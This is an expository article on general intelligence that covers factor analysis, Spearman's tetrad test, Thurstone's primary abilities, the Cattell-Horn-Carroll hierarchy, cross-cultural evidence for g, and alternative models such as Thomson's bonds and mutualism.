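# General intelligence: one common factor, or many abilities that minds share in part

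## Three questions about general intelligence

Psychologists use the term general intelligence for whatever makes performance on very different mental tasks go together. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well at arithmetic, remembering strings of digits and picturing a shape from another side. Across a population, scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single factor lay behind it. The general factor, or g, is a statistical summary of what a set of tests (a "battery") has in common across a population, and does not imply any particular cause.

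Few researchers dispute that scores on different cognitive tests correlate positively. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a 2021 review, describes g, the general factor, as a universal finding from batteries of such tests. It reports that when a large sample of people takes two different and varied batteries, the two resulting g factors correlate highly. It calls the cause of the correlations among test scores a mystery.

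People disagree about what follows from the pattern, and the argument is difficult because "general intelligence" can refer to an answer to any of three questions. Do differences between the members of one population reduce largely to one factor? Does a single mind contain one capacity that serves many tasks? Can minds of different kinds, such as a person, a crow and a computer program, all be placed on one scale? It is easy to answer one of these and assume that the others are settled too. *Extended Intelligence* (2022), which favors studying groups over individuals, lists three assumptions behind much work in psychology and artificial intelligence: that intelligence belongs to individuals, that it is a capacity to perform tasks in any context, and that a single scale can measure all of it. The third assumption does not follow from the first two.

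### Correlation, variance and factors

The question about differences is statistical, and stating it requires a few terms. Variance measures how much scores differ from one another. It is the average of the squared distances between each person's score and the average score, so it is zero if everybody has the same score. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, a person's standing on one test exactly determines their standing on the other. At 0, a high score on one test gives no reason to expect a high or low score on the other. Below 0, people who score high on one test tend to score low on the other.

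The proportion of variance that two tests share is the square of their correlation, so tests that correlate at 0.67 share about 45%. Suppose both tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 15 points, as IQ tests do. If we know nothing about a test-taker, our best guess at their score on one test is 100, and we will typically miss by about 15 points. If we know they scored 120 on the other test, our best guess is about 113, which is 0.67 of the way from 100 to 120. Guessing this way for everyone reduces the average squared error by 45%, which is what it means for the tests to share 45% of their variance. The typical error falls only from 15 points to about 11, so predictions for individuals remain quite uncertain. Tests can share variance without either one influencing the other.

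A factor is an unmeasured variable that statisticians compute from the correlations between tests to summarise them. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. If two tests have only one factor in common, their correlation equals the product of their loadings on it, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 correlate at 0.56. Factor analysis works backwards from the table of correlations, searching for loadings whose products come close to reproducing it.

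One factor does not reproduce the correlations between mental tests well enough. In Spearman's original account, as Kovacs and Conway (2019) summarise it, each test measures one general factor plus something specific to that test. Later studies found that some tests form clusters. For example, vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation, which involves imagining a shape being turned. Psychologists therefore added group factors, such as verbal and visuospatial ability. These factors also correlate with each other, and g is now usually treated as a higher-level factor that summarises their correlations.

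How large is the general factor, g? In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) estimate that different cognitive abilities correlate at roughly 0.45 to 0.50 on average and that g accounts for 35 to 50% of all test variance, which corresponds to typical loadings of about 0.6 to 0.7. The rest of the variance comes from narrower abilities, factors specific to single tests, and measurement error. Whether differences between people reduce "largely" to one factor therefore depends partly on what "largely" means.

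### What cars can show about minds

If a hundred cars of the same model differ only in the condition of their engines, the cars with good engines will do better on tests of acceleration, top speed, climbing a steep hill and pulling a trailer. Every correlation between the tests will be positive, and one factor will account for nearly all the variance. Yet no car contains a general driving part. Each car needs its wheels, gearbox and fuel pump as much as its engine, but those parts don't affect the correlations because they are the same in every car.

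The engine is a single part that serves all four tasks, but the correlations could not have established that. If some owners look after their cars better than others, the careless ones will neglect the brakes, tyres and engine alike, and tests of stopping, cornering and acceleration will correlate. A strong common factor will appear again, although each test now depends mainly on a different part. A shared part can also exist without producing a common factor. If all hundred cars had identical engines in identical condition, the engine factor would disappear, even though every engine would still power its car.

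As for ranking, a factor computed from a hundred cars gives no place to a motorboat.

Real cars show a similar pattern. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, includes an analysis of ten attributes of different car models in which two factors together describe 83% of the variance. The leading factor correlates positively with nine of the attributes, including price, weight, horsepower and turning radius, and negatively with fuel economy. Shalizi calls it the automotive equivalent of g, and it amounts to whether a car is bigger or smaller than average. The example shows that a leading factor can reflect a real property, in this case size, without corresponding to a component.

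The same reasoning applies to people. In *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, Borsboom and Dolan (2006) use it against the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa, who had treated g as an evolved mechanism in every person for solving unfamiliar problems. They compare g to birth weight. Differences in birth weight may be a common cause of later differences in health, athletic ability and survival, and a statistician could infer them from those later differences without weighing anyone. That would not show that birth weight is an organ. They also cite Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of the importance of g, who held that psychologists could in principle study intelligence in a single person but could never have discovered g that way, because g reflects differences between people.

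Percentages of variance can be misread in the same way. Borsboom and three colleagues argue in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (2009) that even if genetic differences account for 80% of the differences in height within a population, it does not follow that genes supplied 80% of any one person's height. If only one person were left alive, that person would still have a height, but there would be no variance to divide. Likewise, when g accounts for 45% of the variance on a test, that does not mean 45% of anyone's answers came from g.

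There is some direct evidence that correlations between abilities can differ depending on whether they are measured between people or within one person over time. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties perform nine tasks of perceptual speed, working memory and memory for recent events on about 100 separate days. This let them compare two sets of correlations, one showing whether people who do better than others on one task also do better on the rest, and the other showing whether a person's good days on one task are also good days on the rest. The day-to-day patterns varied from person to person and differed greatly from the pattern between people, and g was much less prominent in them.

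Gignac and Szodorai interpret the same data as more favourable to g, since the two kinds of memory still rose and fell together within individuals, which makes a common foundation plausible. Neither reading settles what a mind contains, because the data still depend on differences, in this case between a person's good and bad days. A capacity that served every task but stayed constant from day to day would not show up in such data, just as the identical engines would not.

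### Ranking different kinds of mind

Applying g to several kinds of mind, rather than to one population, raises further problems. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that g describes a sample of test-takers and does not measure how general any one of them is. For artificial systems, it is not even clear what the population would be.

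In their worked example, two imaginary agents each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly. One is reliable on easy questions in every subject but gets much worse as the questions get harder. The other is inconsistent at every level of difficulty and gets everything wrong in one of the four subjects. A ranking by total score puts them level and leaves out what a person choosing between them would most want to know. Similarly, in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, Arden and Zietsch (2017) include the ranking of animal species by cognitive ability among their concerns about a review of how intelligence evolved.

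One alternative starts from capabilities. A capability is the ability to do, or learn to do, a given kind of task to a stated standard with stated resources. For example, "can multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, in a minute, nine times out of ten" describes a capability, but "can multiply" is too vague. Capabilities in this sense belong to a single mind, and we can establish whether a mind has one without studying a population.

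### What the word "intelligence" covers

Any scale for comparing minds also needs some agreement about what it measures. In 1986, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts to define intelligence, and each gave a different definition. The closest to a standard definition in psychology comes from a 1997 editorial by Linda Gottfredson, signed by 52 professors. It describes intelligence as an ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience. Gignac and Szodorai object that this is a list of parts. They instead define human intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perception and thought, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity exercised through computational algorithms.

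The best-known formula in computer science comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, allowing for what was built into it, how much experience it has had and how much the tasks differ from that experience. If two programs play the same hundred games equally well, but one needed a thousand times as much practice, Legg and Hutter's formula does not distinguish between them, whereas by Chollet's definition the quicker learner is more intelligent.

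An older distinction between ability and achievement underlies this disagreement. Psychologists use "ability" to mean what a person can bring to an unfamiliar problem, and "achievement" to mean what they have learned to do through instruction and practice. Designers of intelligence tests try to use unfamiliar problems, while bar examiners assume that candidates have studied. Ability and achievement are related but distinct. Gignac and Szodorai report that scores on intelligence tests and academic achievement tests share less than 50% of their variance, which means a correlation below about 0.71.

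Practice can greatly improve performance on one task without improving it on similar ones. A typical adult can repeat back about seven digits. In a 1982 study that Gignac and Szodorai describe, two college students practised this for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits, and one of them later reached 106. In other research, training people on digits did not improve their memory even for letters. A tester who judged the students' general memory by their digit scores alone would have been badly misled.

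This mistake is fairly uncommon when judging people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and Chollet accepts that the skill is good evidence of a wider ability to learn. The inference fails for a machine, because its designers can build in the skill directly or provide as much practice as they like. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing else of note.

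The main positions on general intelligence address different questions among the three, so a person can hold more than one. The oldest is that each mind has a single general ability, which causes the correlations between tests. Other theories hold instead that minds have many abilities, and that the common factor, g, appears because different tests draw on some of the same abilities or because the abilities help one another develop. Chollet and others regard human intelligence as a collection of abilities peculiar to humans and broad by human standards, and think its common factor is of little use for understanding other minds. Another position replaces the single ranking of minds with partial comparisons, in which one mind ranks above another only if it can do everything the other can and something more.

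## Correlations among human test scores

### Spearman's examination marks

Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904) reported tests of 123 people, most of them schoolchildren. At a village school in Berkshire, he measured how finely children could distinguish tones, shades of grey and weights, and collected ratings of their cleverness in school and their common sense outside it. At a preparatory school for Harrow, he tested how well the boys could tell pitches apart and recorded their ranks in the school examinations, adjusted for age.

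His main correlations rest on only 22 of these boys. All 22 were taking music lessons, and Spearman left out the others because musical practice improves a person's ear for pitch. These are his correlations for the four school subjects ("English" means all the lessons that the school taught in English, such as history and geography):

| | Classics | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | |
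| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

All six are positive, but that alone does not show that one factor is enough to explain them. For that we need to look at their pattern. Call the four loadings c, f, e and m. If one factor is enough, each correlation is the product of two loadings. Classics and French correlate at c × f, and English and mathematics at e × m, so multiplying these two correlations gives c × f × e × m. There are two other ways to sort the four subjects into pairs, and each gives the product of the same four loadings. The three results should therefore be equal, whatever the loadings are:

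r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

Many tables of correlations fail this test. If classics and French also drew on a gift for languages that did not help with English or mathematics, the product containing their correlation would be too large. Spearman's figures give:

- classics–French × English–mathematics: 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.531
- classics–English × French–mathematics: 0.78 × 0.67 = 0.523
- classics–mathematics × French–English: 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.469

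The top two agree closely, and the last is about a tenth lower. With 22 boys, a correlation of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.1, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. For the same reason, these data could not have ruled out a second factor. Spearman thought the errors in his school correlations were typically about 0.01, but that estimate is far too small for so few boys.

The same algebra gives the loadings. Multiplying the classics–French correlation by the classics–English correlation and dividing by the French–English correlation gives c², the square of the classics loading. The result is 0.83 × 0.78 / 0.67 = 0.966, so the loading is about 0.98. Replacing English with mathematics gives a loading of 0.93, and replacing French with mathematics gives 0.92. If one factor fully explained the correlations, the three estimates would be equal. Spearman's own estimates, which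 he corrected for measurement error, were 0.99 for classics, 0.86 for mathematics, 0.70 for music and 0.44 for distinguishing weights.

Psychologists call this check the tetrad test because it uses four tests at a time. In 1904 Spearman relied on a looser sign of the same pattern. When he ranked his measures by their correlations with any one of them, the order was nearly the same whichever one he chose. He set out later forms of the criterion in *The Abilities of Man* (1927).

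Spearman also made a bolder claim, that whatever the ratings of intelligence had in common was identical to whatever the tests of the senses had in common. In the village school, the average correlation was 0.55 among the ratings, 0.25 among the sensory tests, and 0.38 between the ratings and the sensory tests. Dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 gives an estimate of about 1 for the correlation between the two common elements. However, *Spearman's School data*, an online reanalysis, points out that the published table ranks two children sixth for cleverness and nobody sixteenth. After correcting this, it finds a correlation of −0.02 between distinguishing tones and distinguishing greys. The corrected figures still give about 1 in Spearman's formula, but with 24 children and two senses that appear unrelated, they are weak support for a perfect correlation.

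Spearman was more careful in describing the common element, which he called "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He also found an exception to his rule. When he compared two Latin papers with two French papers, the estimated correlation between their common elements was 0.86 instead of 1, so each language had something of its own that the single factor did not cover.

### Thurstone's separate abilities

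The American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone thought there were many such exceptions. For *The Factorial Isolation of Primary Abilities* (Thurstone, 1936), he gave 56 tests to 240 student volunteers at the University of Chicago, which took each of them fifteen hours. He extracted twelve factors and felt able to interpret seven: number, visualising, memory, word fluency, verbal relations, perceptual speed and induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples). The factors were uncorrelated, and none was general.

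The independence of Thurstone's primary abilities was partly a result of his method. Correlations limit how many factors a researcher needs, but they don't determine how to define them. Similarly, a surveyor can locate every town on a map by its distance north and east of some point, or by its distance northeast and northwest, without changing where the towns are. Thurstone turned his axes until as many loadings as possible were near zero and the rest were positive, so that each factor belonged to a recognisable group of tests. He also kept the axes at right angles, which forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so he had assumed that the abilities were independent.

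In *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (1941), Thurstone and his wife and colleague, Thelma Gwinn Thurstone, dropped that assumption. They gave 60 tests to 1,154 eighth-graders in fifteen Chicago schools over eleven one-hour sessions, and analysed the 710 children with complete records. The abilities again looked distinct. For example, a test in which children picked out synonyms from a list loaded 0.68 on verbal comprehension and almost zero on word fluency. A test in which they had to think of synonyms for easy words themselves loaded 0.51 on word fluency and almost zero on verbal comprehension.

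But the abilities also correlated with one another. Among the six that the Thurstones could identify most clearly, the correlations ran from 0.03, between number and rote memory, to 0.43, between spatial ability and induction. A single further factor accounted for most of this correlation. Its loadings were 0.72 for verbal comprehension, 0.63 for induction, 0.62 for word fluency, 0.50 for spatial ability, 0.40 for number and 0.14 for rote memory. As with Spearman's subjects, multiplying two abilities' loadings gives the correlation we would expect if they shared only this factor. For verbal comprehension and induction, that is 0.72 × 0.63 = 0.45, and the actual figure was 0.42. The largest error was for spatial ability and induction, with an expected correlation of 0.32 and an actual one of 0.43. The general factor accounted for only 2% of the variance in rote memory.

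The Thurstones accepted that this seemed to support Spearman, but they still wanted schools to describe each child by a profile of six scores. They considered an IQ a perfectly good average of several abilities, but thought it was a mistake to treat it as a measure of a single function. In adults, they had seen only low correlations between abilities, apart from the two verbal ones, and they wondered whether the general factor was strongest in young children. *Factorial analysis of Thurstone's seven primary abilities* (1943) found a general factor among 170 engineering freshmen, so it does not disappear by college age.

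### The hierarchy

Most psychologists now combine the two views by placing a general factor above several broad abilities, with narrower abilities below those. Raymond Cattell and his student John Horn contributed much to the middle level. They distinguished fluid ability, which people use to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, the knowledge and skills people acquire through education and culture. A puzzle made of abstract shapes mainly tests fluid ability, while a vocabulary test mainly tests crystallised ability.

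As Johnson and Bouchard (2005) explain, Cattell and Horn used their theory of fluid and crystallised ability to argue against general intelligence (g), mainly because they expected different batteries of tests to produce different general factors. The theory predicted that genes would influence fluid ability more than crystallised ability, but researchers have repeatedly found otherwise.

In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 data sets and arranged the results in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as knowing the meanings of words. The middle level contains a few broad abilities, including fluid and crystallised ability, and the top level is g. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model merges this scheme with Cattell and Horn's. It is the most widely used model of human abilities, though researchers disagree about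 how many broad abilities it should include, with some counting as many as 17.

In the model, fluid ability is the broad ability closest to g, yet the individual tests with the highest loadings on g tend to be crystallised ones. *More than just 1 g* treats this as a paradox. It can happen because a test's loading on g is its loading on a broad ability multiplied by that ability's loading on g. If a vocabulary test loads 0.90 on crystallised ability, and crystallised ability loads 0.85 on g, the test loads about 0.77 on g. A shape puzzle that loads only 0.70 on fluid ability loads about 0.67 on g, even if fluid ability loads 0.95 on g. So we cannot tell which broad ability is closest to g just by finding the test with the highest loading on g.

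### Different tests, the same factor

Cattell and Horn expected each test battery to have its own general factor. If they were right, g would reflect the preferences of whoever had put the tests together. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) checked this in *Just one g*, using 436 adults from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which also recruited the twins' spouses and relatives. During a week of assessments, the participants took 42 tests from three batteries, whose designers had different ideas about which abilities mattered. The researchers built a separate hierarchy of factors for each battery and found that the three general factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

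This is much better evidence than earlier studies provided. Several had extracted g from a single battery by different statistical methods and found that the results agreed almost perfectly. Johnson and colleagues note that this was close to inevitable because of a theorem Samuel Wilks published in 1938: if many scores all correlate positively, any two weighted averages of them with positive weights will correlate at nearly 1. The theorem does not guarantee such a high correlation between averages from two batteries with different tests.

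The sample was unusual in that many members were related to one another and their average IQ was 118.5 by the norms of 1955. The near-perfect correlations are also between factors, which the model separates from measurement error and from anything specific to a single test. People's total scores on the three batteries would correlate less strongly.

*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the exercise with 500 Dutch seamen, who were similar in age and had a somewhat narrow range of ability. They took five batteries with many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal tests. The batteries' general factors correlated with each other at 0.95 or more, except for the one from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, whose lowest correlation was 0.77. That test has only four tasks, all similar puzzles with shapes. The general factor therefore seems to depend little on the choice of battery as long as the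 battery is varied, but a few tests of one type can give a different result.

### How much of the variance g accounts for

For individual tests, Gignac and Szodorai's range of 35 to 50% fits the Minnesota data fairly well. The 42 loadings ran from 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots, to 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree. Their squares average 38%. Johnson and colleagues suggest "perhaps half" as a rough figure for mental ability in general. They also warn against treating the rest as noise, because parts of it correlate from one battery to another and tests can measure it about as reliably as they measure g.

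The share is much larger for total scores. In three popular intelligence tests, Reynolds, Floyd and Niileksela (2013) found that g explained 82 to 83% of the variance in the overall score. This is because adding up many tests reinforces what they share, while their separate influences partly cancel out. For example, if g accounts for 38% of the variance in each of ten tests, and the other 62% is unrelated from test to test, then g accounts for about 86% of the variance in their total. An IQ score can thus be a good measure of g even though most of the variance on a typical subtest comes from other things.

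### Outside the West

Most of the people in these studies grew up in Europe or North America, with similar schools, so the pattern might be only Western. To test this, Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, collected existing test data from non-industrialised countries and ran a factor analysis on each set. Warne summarised the results in RIOT IQ's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), on the website of his intelligence-test company. The 97 samples included 50,103 people from Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. In 71 samples, the first analysis found a single factor. The other 26 had several factors, and in 23 of these the factors correlated and produced g as a second-level factor. So g appeared in 94 of the 97 samples, and it was about as strong as in Western data.

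*A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* adds a smaller study of 217 adults in Ecuador, who took 11 tests. All 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive and large.

These results make it hard to dismiss the positive manifold as a product of Western schooling or culture, but they do little to explain why it occurs. They also do not support comparisons between countries. Warne and Burningham warn, in a passage quoted on the web annotation site Hypothesis (2019), that their study "says nothing about the relative level of general cognitive ability" in different societies. To compare those levels, researchers would have to show that each test works the same way for each group.

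### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The best-known rejection of g is the theory of multiple intelligences, which the American psychologist Howard Gardner set out in 1983. Its later version has eight intelligences, which Gardner regards as independent: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal, intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalistic (recognising kinds of plants, animals and other natural things). He argues that modern schools value and test only the first two, which together make up a kind of academic intelligence.

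If Gardner's eight intelligences are independent, a person's score in one should not predict their score in another. For the thesis *Beyond g*, Visser gave 200 people two tests for each intelligence, a separate test of general ability, and a personality inventory. Most of the eight included a nonverbal test, which partly addresses Gardner's complaint about academic testing. Visser published the results with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon in 2006. According to RIOT IQ's *The g Factor vs Gardner's Multiple Intelligences*, they found that each of Gardner's domains involved a mixture of g and other cognitive abilities.

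In a passage quoted in RIOT IQ's *Are There Multiple Intelligences in the Human Mind?*, Gardner accepts that nearly every test of ability correlates "at least a little bit" with the others, which is hard to reconcile with fully independent intelligences. A weaker version of his view, that people can be much better at some things than others, is true and does not conflict with g. Spearman observed that the best musician in the preparatory school was far from the top in his studies, even though musical talent correlated with classics at 0.63 across the group. The same boys' musical talent correlated with their ear for pitch at only 0.40, which is surprising if musical intelligence is separate.

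### Limits of the evidence from test scores

All of these findings depend on which tests the researchers chose. Johnson and colleagues left out a test of aesthetic judgement because they did not think it directly relevant to cognitive ability. That was reasonable, but the rule that all mental tests correlate is less impressive if researchers can exclude tests that don't fit it as not really mental. The number of factors also depends on the choice of tests. The Thurstones included three dot-counting tests and obtained a dot-counting factor. If they had used only one, the same differences between children would have looked like a peculiarity of that test.

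A test's g loading also depends on the other tests in the battery. Johnson and colleagues describe a 1987 study in which Robert L. Thorndike placed 17 tests in each of six batteries. The correlations between the tests' loadings in one battery and their loadings in another ranged from 0.52 to 0.94, with a median of 0.83. A test that loads strongly on g in one battery will usually do so in another, but its loading is not a fixed property of the test.

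The correlation between two tests can also differ from one group of people to another. The Thurstones pointed out that a timed vocabulary test that measures verbal ability in schoolchildren might measure only speed in college graduates, who all know the words. Selecting people by their scores also changes the correlation. Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.50 in a population whose scores follow a bell curve. If we keep only the people who scored above average on one of the tests, the correlation falls to about 0.33. Studies of students at selective universities may therefore make g look weaker than it is in the whole population.

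Abilities may also correlate less strongly among more able people. menghu's *The g Factor*, a summary of Arthur Jensen's book of the same name, reports that g accounts for less of the variance in the upper half of the IQ range than in the lower half. Selection alone would not explain this, because the two halves of a bell curve have the same spread.

Different factor models can also describe the same scores about equally well. In a bi-factor model, each test draws directly on a general factor and a group factor, and the two kinds of factor are uncorrelated. Holzinger and Harman (1938) applied this model to the battery that Thurstone had given to his Chicago students. Their group factors closely matched those he had described, even though his analysis had no general factor. The middle of the hierarchy is equally open to dispute, and Johnson and Bouchard favour verbal, perceptual and image-rotation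 abilities over fluid and crystallised ones. As *A gaggle of g's* recounts, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that overlapping group factors could produce Spearman's pattern without a general ability.

An ability that everybody has to the same degree does not affect the correlations among test scores. The Thurstones' tests began with instructions and practice questions so that every child would know what to do. Understanding those instructions took language, attention and the ability to learn from a few examples, and a child without these would have failed all 60 tests.

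## Models that produce the same correlations without a general ability

If every mental test drew on one general ability, all the tests would correlate, and the correlations would pass Spearman's tetrad test. But we can infer a general ability from these correlations only if nothing else would produce them. Thomson described one alternative in 1916, and psychologists have since added others, with enough mathematical detail to check that they produce the same correlations.

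### Thomson's sampling model

Thomson made his point with dice. Suppose one "test" is the total of ten dice, and another is the total of five of those dice and five new ones. Over many throws, the two totals correlate at 0.5. No die affects any other, so the correlation comes entirely from the five dice that both totals include.

The full model replaces the dice with many small, independent elements of the mind, which Thomson called bonds. Each test draws on some of the bonds at random, and a person's score is the sum of what those bonds contribute. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revives the idea and traces it back to 1914.

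Suppose there are N bonds, that people differ in each of them with a variance of 1, and that strength in one bond does not predict strength in another. A test that draws on a fraction p₁ of the bonds adds up p₁N of them, so its scores have a variance of p₁N. Another test draws on a fraction p₂. Because the draws are random, the tests share about p₁p₂N bonds, and only these make their scores vary together. To get the correlation, we divide this number by the two standard deviations:

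r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

For example, if there are 1,000 bonds and one test uses 640 of them and the other uses 360, the tests will share about 230. Dividing 230 by the product of the tests' standard deviations, which is 480, gives a correlation of about 0.48.

That correlation also equals √0.64 × √0.36, or 0.8 × 0.6. Each expected correlation is the product of one number per test, as it would be with a single factor, so the correlations pass the tetrad test whatever fractions the tests use.

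Any draw will differ a little from the expected overlap. With 1,000 bonds, the correlation in the example will typically be within about 0.015 of 0.48. With only 25 bonds, of which the tests use 16 and 9, it will typically differ from 0.48 by about 0.1. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), an online note, explains that in general the model can come as close as we like to the correlations of a factor model, with a probability as high as we like.

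In Thomson's model, a test's loading on the general factor, g, is the square root of the fraction of bonds it uses. A test with a loading of 0.7 uses 49% of them, which is also the share of its variance that g accounts for. Typical loadings are about 0.6 to 0.7, so an ordinary test must use between a third and a half of all the bonds. *A gaggle of g's* points out that the bonds need not make up the whole mind and could be a special reservoir within it. If they did make up the whole mind, a third to a half of them would seem a lot for a few minutes of vocabulary questions.

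### Whether the bonds are g in pieces

If we could add up all N bonds for each person, the total would behave as g would. A test that uses a fraction p of the bonds would correlate with this total at √p, which is the test's loading. Among people with the same total, two tests would on average have no correlation left.

The English psychologist Cyril Burt concluded in 1940 that Thomson had only restated Spearman's theory: "A bushel of wheat is still a bushel", whether or not we count the grains. Deary, Cox and Ritchie, in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* (2016), agree that this may be true of Thomson's mature theory. *A gaggle of g's* similarly objects that the bonds are general intelligence "sliced and diced".

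Burt was right about the arithmetic, but the two accounts differ on what would happen if something in the mind changed. If g were one capacity, such as the speed of nerve signals, improving it would raise scores on every test. If g instead came from 1,000 bonds, improving one bond would slightly raise scores on the tests that used it and leave the others unchanged. Two people with the same total might also have quite different strengths. Thomson insisted that he was saying more than that g was composite, and he described the causes behind factors as "an inextricable tangle".

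The bonds are harder to defend as an account of how people solve problems. Thomson defined a bond only as "some very simple aspect of the causal background", which might be inherited or learned. *A gaggle of g's* objects that many problems have steps that must be done in order, so using more bonds at once would not solve them. Something would have to divide the work and combine the results, and the model includes nothing that does this.

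Spearman objected that the model did not allow for differences between individuals. This is partly right, because the sum of many independent elements varies little compared with its size. If each of 10,000 bonds is present or absent with even odds, about 95% of people will have between 4,900 and 5,100 of them. The correlations would not be affected, since they do not depend on how large the differences are. Thomson replied that people might also differ in the average quality of their bonds. But in that case the bonds are no longer independent, and the explanation again includes a general difference between people.

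Under the model, tests that share no bonds cannot correlate, and a test that uses few bonds cannot have a high loading. Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck argued that some very narrow tests do have high loadings. They also pointed out that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, though the tasks seem similar, and that brain damage can impair one ability while sparing others. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that all of these findings are robust. The objection about narrow tests also assumes that we can tell how many bonds a test uses by looking at it. Nobody can count bonds, which protects the model from this objection but also makes it hard to test.

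Thomson himself wavered about the general factor. In his 1947 obituary of Spearman he wrote, "Probably there is a general factor of intelligence", but in 1951 he removed similar concessions from the last edition of his textbook.

### Mutualism

In Thomson's model, the bonds stay independent throughout life, and tests correlate because each test measures several of them. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), proposed instead that abilities begin independent and become correlated because they help each other grow. For example, a child with better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, and those strategies make short-term memory more efficient. Van der Maas and colleagues adapted equations that ecologists use for species that benefit from one another.

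Let xᵢ be a person's level of ability i. It changes over time according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. Without the sum, this equation describes an S-shaped growth curve: the ability grows at a rate set by aᵢ and levels off at a limit, Kᵢ. The sum adds the help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. Growth rates and limits differ between people, but in the basic model the strengths of the help are the same for everyone.

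Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing through by aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ and rearranging gives

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability settles at its own limit plus the help it receives. Written for all the abilities at once, this is x = K + Mx, and solving for x gives

x = (I − M)⁻¹K

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Growth rates and starting levels have dropped out, so they affect how quickly a person develops but not where they end up.

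With only two abilities, each helping the other with strength m, the solution is

x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂) / (1 − m²)

x₂ = (K₂ + mK₁) / (1 − m²)

If a person's limits are both 10 and m is 0.2, both abilities settle at 12.5. Raising the first limit to 12 lifts the first ability to about 14.6 and the second to about 12.9, even though the second limit has not changed.

Now suppose that the two limits are independent across people and have the same variance, V. Each ability then has a variance of (1 + m²)V / (1 − m²)². Both abilities also contain both limits, so they vary together by 2mV / (1 − m²)². Dividing the second expression by the first gives the correlation:

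r = 2m / (1 + m²)

At m = 0.2, the correlation is about 0.38. No common cause produces it, because a person's limits on different abilities are unrelated and the strength of the help is the same for everyone.

If there are more abilities, much weaker help between them can produce the same correlations. Two abilities that help each other with a strength of 0.05 correlate at only 0.10. van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities, independent limits and the same strength of 0.05 between every pair. The correlations were close to 0.5 (the equations give 0.51), and a single factor fitted them well. Each ability in this simulation depends six times as strongly on its own limit as on any other single limit, but the correlations are high because every ability depends on all sixteen.

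The team also varied how strongly different abilities helped one another. They divided the sixteen abilities into four groups and set the strength of help to 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them. The equations then give correlations of about 0.25 within groups and 0.12 between them, and the simulated scores fitted a hierarchy with four group factors and a general factor above them. When the strengths varied at random around 0.05, the correlations were still generally positive, even though about a fifth of the strengths were negative.

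### Objections to mutualism

Mutualism implies that learning in one area helps development in quite different ones. Kovacs and Conway, in *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), find such strong transfer implausible. They think mutualism better explains how related skills form a cluster, such as verbal ability, than why different clusters correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that transfer is often weak, but that weak links are enough to produce the correlations.

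Each link can be weak, but the links together must have a large effect. In the sixteen-ability simulation, abilities settle on average at four times the level they would reach alone, so three quarters of a typical ability comes from the help of the others. The correlations are very sensitive to the strength of this help. A strength of 0.04 gives correlations of 0.26, and 0.06 gives 0.87. Above about 0.067 the abilities grow without end, which the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction". The growth of real abilities might slow in ways that the simple equations leave out, but in this version the strength of the help has to fall within a fairly narrow range to match human test scores.

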